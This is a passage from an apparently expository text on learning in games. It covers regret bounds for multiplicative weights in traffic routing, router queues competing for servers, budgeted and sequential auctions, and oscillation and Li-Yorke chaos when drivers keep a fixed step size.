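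Anuja Appavoo and colleagues simulated 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights did worse than simple greedy choices, as did a variant that observes only the chosen network. The same group later attributed this to slow stabilisation. This is evidence that small systems can be slow too, so population size is not the only obstacle.

### What a driver would have to know

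To set the step size, a driver needs to know the largest possible cost M, which depends on how many people might take the same road and how slow it would then be. Few drivers have ever seen such a jam, and guessing M ten times too high or too low makes the regret bound about five times larger and requires about 25 times as many rounds. The best step size also depends on how many rounds the driver will play, but a gradually shrinking step works without knowing this and increases the bound by a constant factor.

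Even a driver who knows M may not want to use the step size it gives, because it is so small. The 139-round guarantee on linear roads uses a step size of about 0.2/M, so on a day when the roads split 55 to 45, the odds of taking the busier one fall by 2%. On the two roads with fourth-power costs, the odds of taking a road that is 20% slower than usual fall by about 0.03%. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* makes the general objection that scaling by the worst congestion, which is of order Nᵖ, ensures convergence by making people almost unresponsive to the delays they meet.

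### Rules that predict the next cost

The 1/√T rate covers costs chosen by an adversary, but drivers face other drivers who are also learning, and whose habits change slowly. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, used this with rules that expect the next round's costs to equal the last round's, which amounts to counting the latest cost twice. The regret of such a rule is at most

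α + β · (sum of squared changes in the player's costs) − γ · (sum of squared changes in the player's own probabilities).

In a fixed game, a player's costs change only because other players change their probabilities. If the steps are small enough, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones when we add the inequalities for all players, and only the constants α remain. With n players, costs between 0 and 1 and a step size of 1/(2(n − 1)), the players' total regret is at most 2n(n − 1) · ln d, however long they play. The average social cost therefore approaches the smoothness bound at the rate 1/T. The guarantee for a single player is weaker, because one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret in the sum. Syrgkanis and colleagues prove a bound of order T^(−3/4) on each player's average regret, with a different step size.

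Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) closed that gap in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*. Their rule, which also looks back only one round, keeps every player's total regret below 96√n · (2 + ln d) after any number of rounds, for n players with d actions each. The constants are large, so for 1,000 players with two actions each, this bound falls below the standard one only after about 190 million rounds.

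The fast rates depend on two assumptions. All players must use rules of this kind, although both papers add a safeguard that lets a player fall back to a rate of roughly 1/√T when the others do not. Each player must also observe the expected cost of every action, averaged over the other players' random choices, whereas a driver, for example, sees only the traffic that occurred.

For congestion games the factor n − 1 is larger than necessary, because it covers games in which one player can change another's cost by the full range. On the two identical roads, a driver changes another's cost by at most 1/N of the range. With this bound, the same proof permits a step size of 1/2, and the regret falls below 10% of the optimal cost within about 28 rounds for any number of drivers.

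### Settling for a slightly worse ratio

Learning is easier in this example than in real driving because the players see expected costs. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning in Games* that if two players start by choosing between two identical roads with equal probability and see expected costs, they never change those probabilities and have no regret. If they see realised costs, their random choices make their regret fluctuate by order 1/√T, and the fast rate disappears.

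Foster and colleagues recover a fast rate by aiming slightly lower. A rule has low approximate regret if, for a chosen ε,

(1 − ε) · (total cost paid) ≤ (total cost of the best fixed action) + A/ε,

where A does not grow with T, or grows only slowly. Ordinary multiplicative weights satisfies this with A = ln d and step size ε when costs lie between 0 and 1. Using it in place of the regret condition in the smoothness proof gives

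average social cost ≤ [λ · OPT + n · ln d/(εT)]/(1 − μ − ε).

For atomic affine games with ε = 0.05, the factor on OPT is 2.70 instead of 2.5, and the remaining term shrinks as n/T, compared with n²/T for Syrgkanis and colleagues. Players need to observe only realised costs, and the guarantee also holds with high probability. There are also versions for players who see only the cost of the action they took, but their bound has an extra term of order d · log T/ε.

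If ε has to shrink along with the target error, the number of rounds again grows as one over the error squared, but it is proportional to r instead of r². On three roads with fourth-power costs, a 10% error takes about 84,000 rounds instead of 360,000, which is still more than two centuries of daily trips.

The table compares the general guarantees for 1,000 drivers on the two identical linear roads. Costs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each driver is small enough for the non-atomic constants to apply.

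| Rule | Guarantee | Costs each player sees | Rounds for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, standard bound | Average regret at most √(ln d/(2T)) | Realised, every action | 139 |
| Multiplicative weights, bound of Foster and colleagues | Low approximate regret with A = ln d | Realised, every action | 810 |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | Regrets of all players add up to at most 2n(n − 1) · ln d | Expected, every action | 27,700 |
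| Soleymani and Piliouras | Each player's regret at most 96√n · (2 + ln d) | Expected, every action | 163,500 |

The oldest bound is the best here. The newer ones are better when the error must be very small, when there are few players, or, for low approximate regret, when the worst cost is far higher than the usual cost.

### How close single days come to equilibrium

Average cost could be low even if costs swing widely from day to day. *Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010) proves that no-regret drivers in a non-atomic network are close to equilibrium on most days once their regret is small enough. A day counts as close if the average trip costs at most ε more than the lowest-cost trips available that day, and all but a fraction ε of days qualify, whichever no-regret rules the drivers use. So a driver among them cannot find another strategy that does much better on more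 than a small share of days.

For linear costs, part of the proof is short. Let f̂ be the average of the daily traffic flows. Because costs are linear, a route's average cost over time equals its cost under f̂. The total cost is convex in the flow, so the cost of f̂ is at most the average daily cost. The average daily cost exceeds the cost of the best fixed routes by at most the regret, so f̂ is close to equilibrium.

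Extending the guarantee from the average to single days requires costs that do not rise too steeply. In an example by Blum and colleagues, one road is free up to a load of 1/3 and costs 1 above it, and the other is free up to 2/3 and costs 1 above it. At equilibrium, every driver's cost is zero. But if slightly more than a third of the traffic takes the first road on odd days, and slightly more than two thirds takes the second on even days, each road costs 1 on half the days. Either road would then have cost a driver 1/2 on average, so drivers who incur a cost of 1 on about half the days have almost no regret. Yet on every day at least a third of the traffic incurs a cost of 1 while the other road is free.

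The number of rounds needed depends on the network and on what drivers observe. Getting regret below ε takes on the order of log m/ε² rounds on m parallel roads, and m³/ε² rounds on a general network with m roads if drivers learn only their own total travel time. A guarantee that holds on most single days takes far more rounds, because regret has to fall to the order of the fourth power of the error allowed on those days.

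On the two identical linear roads, a split of 1/2 + δ to 1/2 − δ makes the average driver's travel time 2Nδ² longer than an even split does. To guarantee a split no worse than 55 to 45 on nine days out of ten, average regret must be below N/2,000, which takes about 1.4 million daily rounds. The number is this large because the guarantee has to cover every no-regret rule, including ones that swing back and forth. Multiplicative weights with the 139-round step size, starting from a split of 90 to 10, comes within 55 to 45 in about 25 days and stays there.

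Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, show that this good behaviour holds generally for that rule. In non-atomic congestion games, if players use multiplicative weights with suitably shrinking steps, their daily play converges to the set of equilibria, not just their average play. A broader class of rules, which keep regret small when later costs count for less, is guaranteed to converge only on average. These results concern only the limit, so they leave open how long a large population with unscaled steps would swing first.

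### When players come and go

Long horizons raise another difficulty, since people move house or change jobs. In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) let each player leave after every round with probability p, so a player stays for 1/p rounds on average. A new player with an arbitrary type, such as a different origin and destination, takes the vacant place, and nobody announces the change.

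Driver turnover does little harm on the two identical roads because a newcomer has the same choices as the driver who left. The 139-round calculation applies to the average stay instead of a fixed horizon. A 10% error therefore allows a daily replacement probability p of about 0.7%, or seven new drivers a day among 1,000.

In a general network, one newcomer can change the optimal route of many other drivers. The smoothness proof compares each player with their part of the optimum, and no-regret learning gives no guarantee when that part keeps changing. Lykouris and colleagues therefore assume adaptive learners, whose regret is small over every stretch of rounds and not only over the whole history. Known learning rules keep this regret below C · √(L · ln(dT)) over L rounds, with C less than 2. Their proof also replaces the optimum with a nearly optimal solution in which each player's part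 seldom changes.

If a player's part changes K times, the rounds split into K + 1 stretches, each with a fixed target. The player's total regret over these stretches is at most C · √((K + 1) · T · ln(dT)). So if the target changes in a share q of the rounds, each player's regret is at most roughly C · √(q · ln(dT)) per round, and the rest of the smoothness proof still works.

The remaining task is to show that a stable solution exists. For congestion games, Lykouris and colleagues take it from an algorithm that satisfies a form of differential privacy. Such an algorithm computes a nearly optimal routing in which one person's data hardly affects anyone else's route, so one person's replacement hardly affects it either. With affine costs whose slopes are positive and constants nonnegative, the total cost is at most

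(5/2) · (1 + ε) times the sum of the optimal costs, if p ≤ c · ε⁴/(m¹⁰ · ln T),

where m is the number of resources. The factor c depends on the cost functions and falls only as a power of log n when the number of players n grows.

The weak dependence on n is the main achievement. If players could only restart their learning after each announced change, they would need long periods with no change, and p would have to shrink like 1/n. Here, on a fixed network, the number of players replaced per round can grow almost in proportion to n. But for two roads and ε = 0.1, the explicit constants put the guaranteed rate below one replacement per player in 10¹² rounds, compared with one in 139 from the direct calculation.

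Auctions allow more realistic turnover rates. When each bidder wants one item and items sell in separate first-price auctions, a change in one bidder's values can change the whole optimal assignment. Lykouris and colleagues round the values and assign items greedily, highest value first, which loses a factor of 2 in welfare but moves few bidders at each change. Adaptive learners are then guaranteed about a quarter of the optimal welfare, compared with the usual bound of a half for a fixed population. The permitted p depends on the ratio between the smallest and largest values, and at most logarithmically on the numbers of bidders and items.

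Foster and colleagues later allowed more turnover by using a version of low approximate regret for moving targets. Its additive term is (1 + K) · A/ε, so the loss per round is proportional to the rate of change q, rather than to √q as with adaptive regret. A slightly noisy version of multiplicative weights has this property.

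## Rounds linked by queues, purchases or budgets

The learning guarantees so far assume that every round starts afresh. This is reasonable for the morning rush hour, because Monday's traffic jam has cleared by Tuesday. But the assumption fails in a computer network, where routers resend packets of data that did not get through, and in a series of auctions, where a bidder who buys today has less money tomorrow.

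Let z_t be the state at the start of round t, such as the number of packets waiting. If the game is smooth in every state, the inequality for repeated play still holds in each round, but with a different benchmark:

C(sᵗ) ≤ λ · OPT(z_t) + μ · C(sᵗ) + δ_1(t) + … + δ_k(t),

where OPT(z_t) is the lowest cost possible in the state that earlier rounds left behind. Averaging over rounds no longer compares play with a fixed optimum, because bad play in the past raises OPT(z_t) too. The regret step also fails, as it can when players come and go, because the optimal action behind each δ_i(t) can now change with the state. Regret also takes the recorded states as given, so it ignores how a different action would have changed later rounds.

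### Routers that compete for servers

*Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) studies a game in which queues link the rounds. Each of n routers holds a queue of packets. In every round, router i receives a new packet with probability a_i and, if any packets are waiting, sends the oldest one to a server of its choice. Server j tries to process only the oldest packet it receives, and succeeds with probability q_j. Unprocessed packets return to their queues. A router learns only whether its own packet was processed.

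A ratio of costs is of little use here, because the backlog in a badly run system grows forever. Gaitonde and Tardos instead ask whether the system is stable, meaning that the expected value of every power of the number of waiting packets stays bounded over time. They measure inefficiency by how much more server capacity selfish routers need to keep the system stable than a central scheduler would.

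Number the routers and servers from the highest rate to the lowest. A central scheduler can keep the system stable exactly when

q_1 + … + q_k > a_1 + … + a_k for every k up to n.

The condition is necessary because the k busiest routers send at most k packets per round and so can use at most k servers at once.

Selfish routers can build up a growing backlog even when this condition holds comfortably. Suppose two routers each receive a packet in 51% of rounds, and one server always succeeds while the other succeeds 49% of the time. If both routers always use the fast server, each gets a packet through in about 50% of rounds. Switching to the slow server would lower that to 49%, so neither router has any regret. But an average of 1.02 packets arrive per round and only one leaves, so the backlog grows by about one packet every 50 rounds.

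### Why doubling the capacity is enough

Gaitonde and Tardos proved that the system is stable if q_1 + … + q_k is more than twice a_1 + … + a_k for every k and the routers have low regret with high probability over each sufficiently long window of rounds. A router may base its choices on its past results and the age of its oldest packet, but not on the length of its queue. Known learning rules meet the regret condition without information about what other servers would have done.

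The proof follows the age T_i of the oldest packet at each router, using the potential

Φ = ½ · (sum over i of a_i · T_i · (T_i − 1)).

Router i has roughly a_i · T_i packets waiting, so Φ is roughly the number of packets older than τ, summed over all ages τ. It is therefore enough to show that, for every τ, the servers clear packets older than τ faster than other packets reach that age.

Fix τ and a window of w rounds, and suppose that k routers still hold packets older than τ at the end of the window. The k best servers have about w · (q_1 + … + q_k) chances to process a packet successfully. Let A be the number of these chances that went to old packets, and B the number that did not.

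- The servers cleared at least A old packets.
- Each of the k routers could have used any of the B missed chances, because its old packet would have had priority. A router with low regret clears about as many packets as it would have cleared by always using any one of the k servers, so it cleared at least about B/k. The k routers together cleared at least about B.

These routers therefore clear at least about (A + B)/2 old packets, which is half of the available capacity. Over the same window, at most about w · (a_1 + … + a_k) of their packets pass the age τ. If capacity is more than double the arrivals, Φ tends to fall whenever it is large. By a theorem of Robin Pemantle and Jeffrey Rosenthal, a random process that drifts downward from high values and makes no extreme jumps has bounded averages for all time, so the average backlog stays bounded.

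The factor of 2 cannot be lowered. Suppose that 100 routers each receive a packet in 1.01% of rounds. One server always succeeds, and 99 others each succeed 0.99% of the time. If every router uses the perfect server, each gets a packet through in 1% of rounds, which is more than the 0.99% it would get at another server. The backlog still grows, even though total capacity is 1.96 times the arrival rate. With more routers, this ratio approaches 2.

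The guarantee also depends on priority for older packets. If servers choose at random among the packets they receive, Gaitonde and Tardos construct systems that remain unstable even with spare capacity of order n^(1/3). Many routers with little traffic crowd the best servers, and a busy router that needs those servers has no better chance than the others. With priority, the busy router's packets are served first once they are old enough, which drives the other routers to slower servers.

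### Why patience helps

In the example with two routers, suppose one sends 5% of its packets to the slow server. When both have packets waiting, the fast server still clears one packet per round and the slow server clears another 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.0245. The total of 1.0245 exceeds the 1.02 arrivals per round, so the backlog stops growing.

A router that on some rounds accepts a 49% chance of clearing a packet instead of a 50% chance lets the other router clear its queue faster. The other router then has newer packets, so the first router's packets win priority more often at the fast server. A no-regret learner misses this benefit because regret is calculated with the packets' ages held fixed.

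*Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) therefore analyses a game in which each router chooses fixed probabilities of using the servers and tries to minimise the long-run rate at which its oldest packet ages. Every Nash equilibrium is stable if q_1 + … + q_k exceeds a_1 + … + a_k by a factor of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for every k. Stability here has a weaker meaning, that the age of the oldest packet grows more slowly than time. Unlike patient players in repeated games, the routers do not use threats, because their probabilities never respond to what others have done.

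The constant comes from random collisions. Suppose n routers each pick one of n perfect servers at random. This is an equilibrium because all servers are equally crowded, so no router gains by favouring one. A given server receives no packet with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e as n grows, so about 37% of the servers are idle in each round. The system can therefore handle only about 0.63 packets per router per round, while a scheduler could handle almost 1.

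Proving that no equilibrium is worse requires a different method from smoothness. Comparing the equilibrium with a switch to one other server gives only the factor 2. Gaitonde and Tardos instead move probability gradually from overcrowded servers to underused ones, and show that the routers falling behind fastest never get better service along the way. The process ends at a symmetric pattern like the random one above, whose service rate is easy to calculate, so the equilibrium must be at least as good.

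This result is about equilibria and does not show that learners would reach one. In simulations, standard learning rules settled on the short-sighted pattern. Gaitonde and Tardos left open whether some natural rule would do better.

### Servers that can hold a packet

Servers in real networks usually have a small buffer. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, let each server hold one packet, which it keeps trying to process while rejecting any others. A router now counts a success when a server accepts its packet. With this change, servers can choose at random among the packets they receive. Abel and colleagues proved that a capacity of three times the total arrival rate is enough if every router receives packets in less than half of the rounds, and that at least twice that rate is necessary. In their simulations of three routers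 and three servers, backlogs began to grow steadily only when arrivals exceeded about 90% of capacity.

Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, found that the exact factor is 1/(1 − a_max), where a_max is the highest arrival rate allowed. The factor is 2 when a_max is 1/2, and about 1.01 when no router receives packets in more than 1% of rounds.

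The main step of the proof is short. Let a be the total arrival rate, q the total capacity, and b the fraction of rounds in which the least busy server holds a packet. In all other rounds, that server would have accepted a packet from anyone. A router with a long queue and no regret has therefore had packets accepted in at least a fraction 1 − b of rounds, so the longest queue grows by at most a_max − (1 − b) per round. Every server is busy at least a fraction b of the time, so the total backlog grows by at most a − bq. Multiplying the first rate by q and adding the second gives

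q · (a_max − 1 + b) + a − bq = a − (1 − a_max) · q.

The unknown b cancels, so the total backlog plus q times the longest queue tends to fall whenever q exceeds a/(1 − a_max).

Without buffers, small routers could still need almost twice the capacity, as the example with 100 routers shows. In that example, a slow server that nobody uses would process only about one packet in a hundred. With a buffer, it would certainly accept a packet. Regret overstates the benefit of using this server, because every round in which it was empty is counted as a missed success, although it would have filled up if a router had really used it. Ignoring the state therefore pushes routers toward idle servers in this case.

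Ignoring the state can reduce a router's throughput even when it has no competitors. Suppose a router has 99 servers, each of which finishes its packet with probability 1% per round. If the router picks servers at random, it has no regret, and the servers accept half of its packets. If it uses them in rotation, they accept 63%. Palma Foster and Tardos prove that a no-regret router always achieves at least 77% of the best possible rate.

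### Items sold one after another

Purchases can link rounds as well. Suppose two items are sold one after the other in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidder 1 values each item at 5 and both at 10. Bidder 2 values either item at 4 and has no use for a second.

If bidder 1 wins the first item, bidder 2 will bid up to 4 for the second, so bidder 1 gains only 1 from it. If bidder 2 wins the first item, bidder 1 gets the second for nothing and gains 5. Winning the first item is therefore worth 5 + 1 − 5 = 1 to bidder 1, who bids 1 and loses to bidder 2. The total value is 9 instead of 10.

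The valuations in this example come from Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos. Their *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* studies subgame perfect equilibria in which every bidder knows all the values and all the upcoming sales. If every bidder wants only one item, every pure equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare, and every mixed one at least a quarter.

The proof for pure equilibria again compares each bidder with a simple alternative. Let item j be the one that bidder i receives in the optimum, and p_j its equilibrium price. The bidder could follow their equilibrium strategy until item j came up, bid just above p_j, and then drop out. Other bidders would see no change before that auction, and their later reactions would not matter to a bidder who wants only one item. The value that bidder i gets in equilibrium is therefore at least their value for item j minus p_j. Summing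 over bidders shows that equilibrium welfare is at least the optimum minus total revenue. Revenue cannot exceed welfare, so welfare is at least half of the optimum. In the worst example that Paes Leme and colleagues give, the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 3/2, because one bidder lets a nearly worthless rival win the first item, knowing that a similar one will be cheaper later.

The guarantee disappears when bidders want several items and each item adds less value the more they already have. In a counterexample with four bidders, bidders 1 and 2 each value the first k items at about 1 apiece and one particular later item at about 2. Bidders 3 and 4 place very little value on the first k items. If bidders 3 and 4 win all of these, bidder 4 then buys a different later item, and bidders 1 and 2 get theirs almost for free. If bidder 1 or 2 takes even one early item, bidder 3 outbids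 bidder 4 for that other item, and bidder 4 competes with bidders 1 and 2 for theirs, which wipes out their gains. Bidders 1 and 2 therefore let all the early items go. The total value is about 8 and the optimum is about k + 8, so with k = 100 the optimum is 13.5 times as high.

Second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, have no efficiency guarantee even when an item's value to a bidder doesn't depend on what else they hold, because bidders can use high bids as threats and signals without paying what they bid. First-price auctions always reach the optimum in this case. They also do so when a buyer assembles a network by holding a separate auction for each link, if each builder can supply only one link.

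Selling everything at once avoids the problem with later prices. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) cites a proof by Syrgkanis and Tardos that simultaneous first-price auctions have a price of anarchy of at most e/(e − 1).

### Bidders with budgets

Advertisers who buy space on web pages enter thousands of auctions a day on a fixed budget, so each purchase leaves less money for later ones. Welfare in the usual sense is a poor benchmark here, because a bidder who values an item at 100 but has only 10 to spend cannot outbid a richer rival who values it at 20. Researchers therefore use liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's total value only up to their budget. This is the most that a seller who knew every bidder's values and budget could charge for the same allocation.

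Advertisers usually leave bidding to software that multiplies the advertiser's value in each auction by a factor of at most 1. The software adjusts this factor to spend the budget at the right speed, which is known as pacing. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that if all bidders use a standard pacing rule, expected liquid welfare over a long series of auctions is at least about half of the optimum. The result covers first-price and second-price auctions and does not require the factors to converge. Bidders' values may be correlated within a round but must be independent across rounds and come from the same distribution. A December 2025 version of the paper extends the guarantee to several other gradient-based rules.

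Low regret alone does not guarantee high liquid welfare in second-price auctions. Suppose that two bidders value every item at 1, and that over 1,000 rounds one has a budget of 10 and the other a budget of 1,000. The poorer bidder always bids 1 and the richer one always bids 0. The poorer bidder wins everything for free, and the richer one has no regret, since outbidding would mean paying 1 for an item worth 1. Liquid welfare is 10, while giving every item to the richer bidder would produce 1,000.

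First-price auctions rule this out, because the poorer bidder would have to pay 1 for each item and would run out of money after ten rounds. Fikioris and Tardos (2022), in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, proved a general bound for them, with no assumption about how values arise except an upper limit. Suppose that each bidder's utility is at least 1/γ of what the best fixed factor would have given against the same rival bids, apart from a small regret term. The optimal liquid welfare is then at most about

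γ + 1/2 + O(1/γ)

times the liquid welfare achieved. For no-regret bidders, with γ = 1, the bound is 1 + √2, about 2.41.

The proof is based on what a bidder would have gained by bidding a fixed fraction θ of their value. If this had used up the budget B, the bidder would have bought items worth at least about B/θ, for a gain of about (1/θ − 1) · B. If the budget had not run out, it would not have mattered, and the usual argument for auctions without budgets applies. With θ = 1/√2, the two cases give the bound for γ = 1.

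The true value for γ = 1 is at least 2. For example, suppose two bidders each have a budget of 10 over 1,000 rounds, and the first values every item at 1 while the second values every item at 0.01. If the first bidder wins everything at a price of 0.01, liquid welfare is 10. Giving the first bidder ten items and the second the rest would raise it to 19.9. Neither bidder has much regret, since the first already gets every item at a low price and the second would gain nothing by paying more.

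If values and rival bids can follow any pattern, no learning rule can guarantee γ = 1, because a bidder cannot know whether to save money for later. Fikioris and Tardos give a rule that guarantees γ = T/B for a bidder with budget B over T rounds, when no item is worth more than 1. If the budget would cover a fifth of the rounds at a price of 1, then γ = 5, and the bound would be about 5.6 if every bidder achieved this guarantee.

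They also prove a bound of about 2.62 for no-regret bidders who gain less from an item the more they already have, a case where farsighted bidders can lose almost everything. The results are consistent because the equilibrium with unlimited loss involves high regret. In it, bidders 1 and 2 let a hundred items worth 1 each go for almost nothing in order to influence later auctions. A no-regret learner would have bought them, because regret is calculated with the later bids held fixed.

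Work from 2026 studies auctions that share a budget but run at the same time. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* uses linear programming to recover tight bounds for coarse correlated equilibria of first-price auctions. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* restricts each bidder to a single pacing factor for all items.

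## Learning rules that oscillate or become chaotic

Players who use multiplicative weights update have vanishing regret only if they react less and less strongly over time. Commuters may not, since someone who has driven the same route for ten years can still change roads after one bad morning. Chotibut and colleagues therefore keep the step size fixed, and prove that drivers can then swing between two simple roads forever, although the price of anarchy on those roads is 1.

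### A map for two roads

N drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, choose between two roads. If a share x of them takes road 1, that road costs αNx and road 2 costs βN(1 − x), where α and β add up to 1. At equilibrium the two costs are equal, so the share on road 1 is b = β. The social cost is

N²[αx² + β(1 − x)²] = N²[(x − b)² + b(1 − b)],

which is lowest at x = b, so the equilibrium is also the optimum.

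Every day the drivers learn what both roads cost and multiply the probability of each road by (1 − ε)^cost, where ε is the step size. This is the rule from the learning guarantees, with η = ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is close to ε when ε is small. All drivers start with the same probabilities, so x is both the probability that a driver takes road 1 and the share of traffic on it. The costs of the roads differ by N(x − b), so the next day's share x′ satisfies

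x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) · e^(−a(x − b)), with a = N · ln(1/(1 − ε)).

A road's odds fall when it carries more than its equilibrium share and rise when it carries less. The number of drivers and the step size matter only through a, so doubling the traffic has the same effect as doubling η.

Suppose the roads are identical, so that b = 1/2, and 60% of drivers start on road 1. With a = 4, the share the next day is 50.1%, almost the equilibrium. With a = 10, each correction overshoots the equilibrium, and the share goes from 60% to 36%, then to 70%, 24% and 81%.

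To find where this starts, let the share be b + d, with d small. The rule lowers the logarithm of the odds by a · d. Near b, a small change in the log odds changes the share by b(1 − b) times as much. The next day's deviation is therefore

d′ = [1 − a · b(1 − b)] · d.

If a · b(1 − b) is below 1, the share approaches b from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots by less each day and still converges. Above 2, it overshoots by more each day. The equilibrium therefore loses stability at

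a = 2/(b(1 − b)),

which is 8 for identical roads, about 9.5 for b = 0.7 and about 22 for b = 0.9.

The equilibrium cost of either road is N · b(1 − b), so the equilibrium is unstable when η times this cost exceeds 2. If congestion accounts for 20 minutes of the usual trip, the threshold is η = 0.1 per minute, which means drivers reduce their odds of choosing a road by about 10% for every minute it was slower than the other. If traffic doubles on the same roads, the usual delay rises to 40 minutes and the threshold falls to about 5% per minute. Travel time unrelated to traffic has no effect on the threshold if it is the same on both roads.

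The swings occur despite Rosenthal's potential function. The potential falls whenever one driver moves to a faster road, but here many drivers move on the same day, and together they can overshoot its minimum, so that it starts to rise again.

### The two-day cycle

Chotibut and colleagues proved that, on identical roads, traffic converges to the equilibrium when a is at most 8, unless everyone starts on one road. When a is above 8, almost every starting split leads to a cycle that repeats every two days.

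We can calculate the cycle directly. Let the share on road 1 alternate between (1 + u)/2 and (1 − u)/2, where u measures the size of the swing. The odds then alternate between (1 + u)/(1 − u) and its inverse, so the log odds must change by 2 · ln((1 + u)/(1 − u)), which equals 4 · artanh(u). The rule changes them by a · u/2. Therefore

artanh(u) = au/8.

Since artanh(u) is larger than u for every u between 0 and 1, this equation has a nonzero solution only when a is above 8. The social cost on each of the two days is proportional to ((1 + u)/2)² + ((1 − u)/2)² = (1 + u²)/2, compared with 1/2 at the optimum, so the average cost is 1 + u² times the optimum.

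| a | Share on the busier road | Average cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 78% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.50 |
| 12 | 93% | 1.74 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.97 |

The cost rises quickly once the equilibrium is unstable. Just above the threshold, 1% more traffic raises the ratio by about 3%.

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, were the first to prove that this rule can cycle or become chaotic in a congestion game. They studied two players and two links. If both players start with the same probabilities and see expected costs, their probabilities follow the map above, and the paper's cycle is the one for a = 10. With only two players, this requires an extreme reaction. A link costs 1/2 for one user and 1 for two, and a player who sees that difference cuts the odds of choosing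 the crowded link by a factor of about 150. In a large population, a mild reaction by each driver can have the same effect because the costs are larger.

### Unequal roads and chaos

When the roads differ, raising a further takes the traffic beyond the two-day cycle. In simulations with b = 0.7, Chotibut and colleagues found that as a rises, the traffic first settles at the equilibrium, then repeats every two days, then every four, and finally becomes irregular. The intervals of a between successive doublings of the cycle length shrink each time by a factor close to 4.669, a constant that Mitchell Feigenbaum found in other systems that become chaotic through repeated doubling.

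Chotibut and colleagues proved chaos by showing that a three-day cycle exists for every b other than 1/2 once a is large enough. For example, let b = 1/3 and a = 21, more than twice the stability threshold of 9. On the first day 95% of drivers take road 1, on the second almost nobody does, on the third 5% do, and then the pattern repeats. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke showed in a 1975 paper that if a continuous map of an interval into itself has a cycle of length three, it also has cycles of every other length. Such a map also has an uncountable set of starting points whose paths follow no regular pattern, and the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often. This property is known as Li-Yorke chaos.

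They also measured the variety of possible histories by labelling each day "near equilibrium", "road 1 overused" or "road 2 overused". When a is large enough, the number of different label sequences that the rule can produce grows exponentially with the number of days. If the traffic always settled down, every sequence would end in an unbroken run of "near equilibrium".

Drivers can see regular traffic even when the system has Li-Yorke chaos. In the example with b = 1/3, only the three-day cycle is stable, so a commuter would see a regular pattern. Irregular paths exist, but the starting points that produce them are so rare that a random start would miss them. In the chaotic example of Palaiopanos and colleagues (b = 3/4, a = 24), the three-day cycle has shares of about 42%, 99.9% and 83%. It is unstable, so traffic near it moves away. Their plots show that small differences in the starting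 point lead to very different play.

The cost can also depend on where the drivers start. At b = 0.61, for some values of a, Chotibut and colleagues found two stable cycles with swings of different sizes, and the starting point determines which one the drivers end up in.

Traffic on identical roads can also become chaotic when there are more than two. If roads 1 and 2 of three identical roads start with equal traffic, their traffic stays equal, so the share on road 3 follows the map for two roads with b = 1/3. Chotibut and colleagues use this reduction to prove Li-Yorke chaos for any number of roads with linear costs, except in the case of two identical roads. The proof covers only starts of this special kind.

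### Why the averages look normal

The average share on road 1 converges to b, however much the daily share swings. After T days, the log odds of road 1 equal their starting value minus a times the sum of (x_t − b) over those days. The rule pushes extreme shares back towards the middle, so the log odds stay within fixed limits, and so does the sum. The average deviation from b is this sum divided by T, so it tends to zero as T grows.

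With linear costs, the average cost of each road then also converges to its equilibrium value, N · b(1 − b). Someone who counted cars and timed trips for a year would find the equilibrium averages on both roads. But the average driver has a higher cost than either road's average, because more drivers are on a road on the days when it is slow. Averaging the formula for the social cost gives

average cost / optimal cost = 1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b)),

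where Var(x) is the variance of the daily share. In the two-day cycle, Var(x) is u²/4 and b(1 − b) is 1/4, which gives 1 + u² as before. In the three-day example the ratio is about 1.86. It can never exceed 2 on roads with linear costs, because a share that stays between 0 and 1 and averages b has a variance of at most b(1 − b).

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* relates this to the gradient equilibrium, a recent solution concept that only requires the cost difference between the roads to average out to zero. The Wardrop equilibrium, the two-day cycle and the chaotic paths all meet this condition, so it does not determine which of them drivers will follow or what their costs will be.

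### Steeper costs

On linear roads the damage is at most a factor of 2. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, which Piliouras, Gemp, Liu and Marris published in July 2026, extends the result to two identical roads that cost xᵖ when x drivers use them. With a = Nᵖ · ln(1/(1 − ε)), the equilibrium loses stability at

a = 2^(p+1)/p.

For p = 1 the threshold is η · N = 4, whereas Chotibut and colleagues get 8, only because they use different units of cost. They let α and β add up to 1, so each of two identical roads costs half its load, while here each costs its full load. In the units used here, their formula also gives 4.

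Above the threshold, almost every start leads to a two-day cycle in which the share alternates between σ and 1 − σ. The average cost relative to the optimum is

2ᵖ · [σ^(p+1) + (1 − σ)^(p+1)],

which tends to 2ᵖ as a grows and σ tends to 0. For p = 4, the usual exponent in traffic engineering, this limit is 16. The price of anarchy on these roads is still 1, and even the worst network with such costs has a price of anarchy of only about 2.15. For large p, the equilibrium bound grows like p/ln p while the cost of the cycle doubles with each extra degree.

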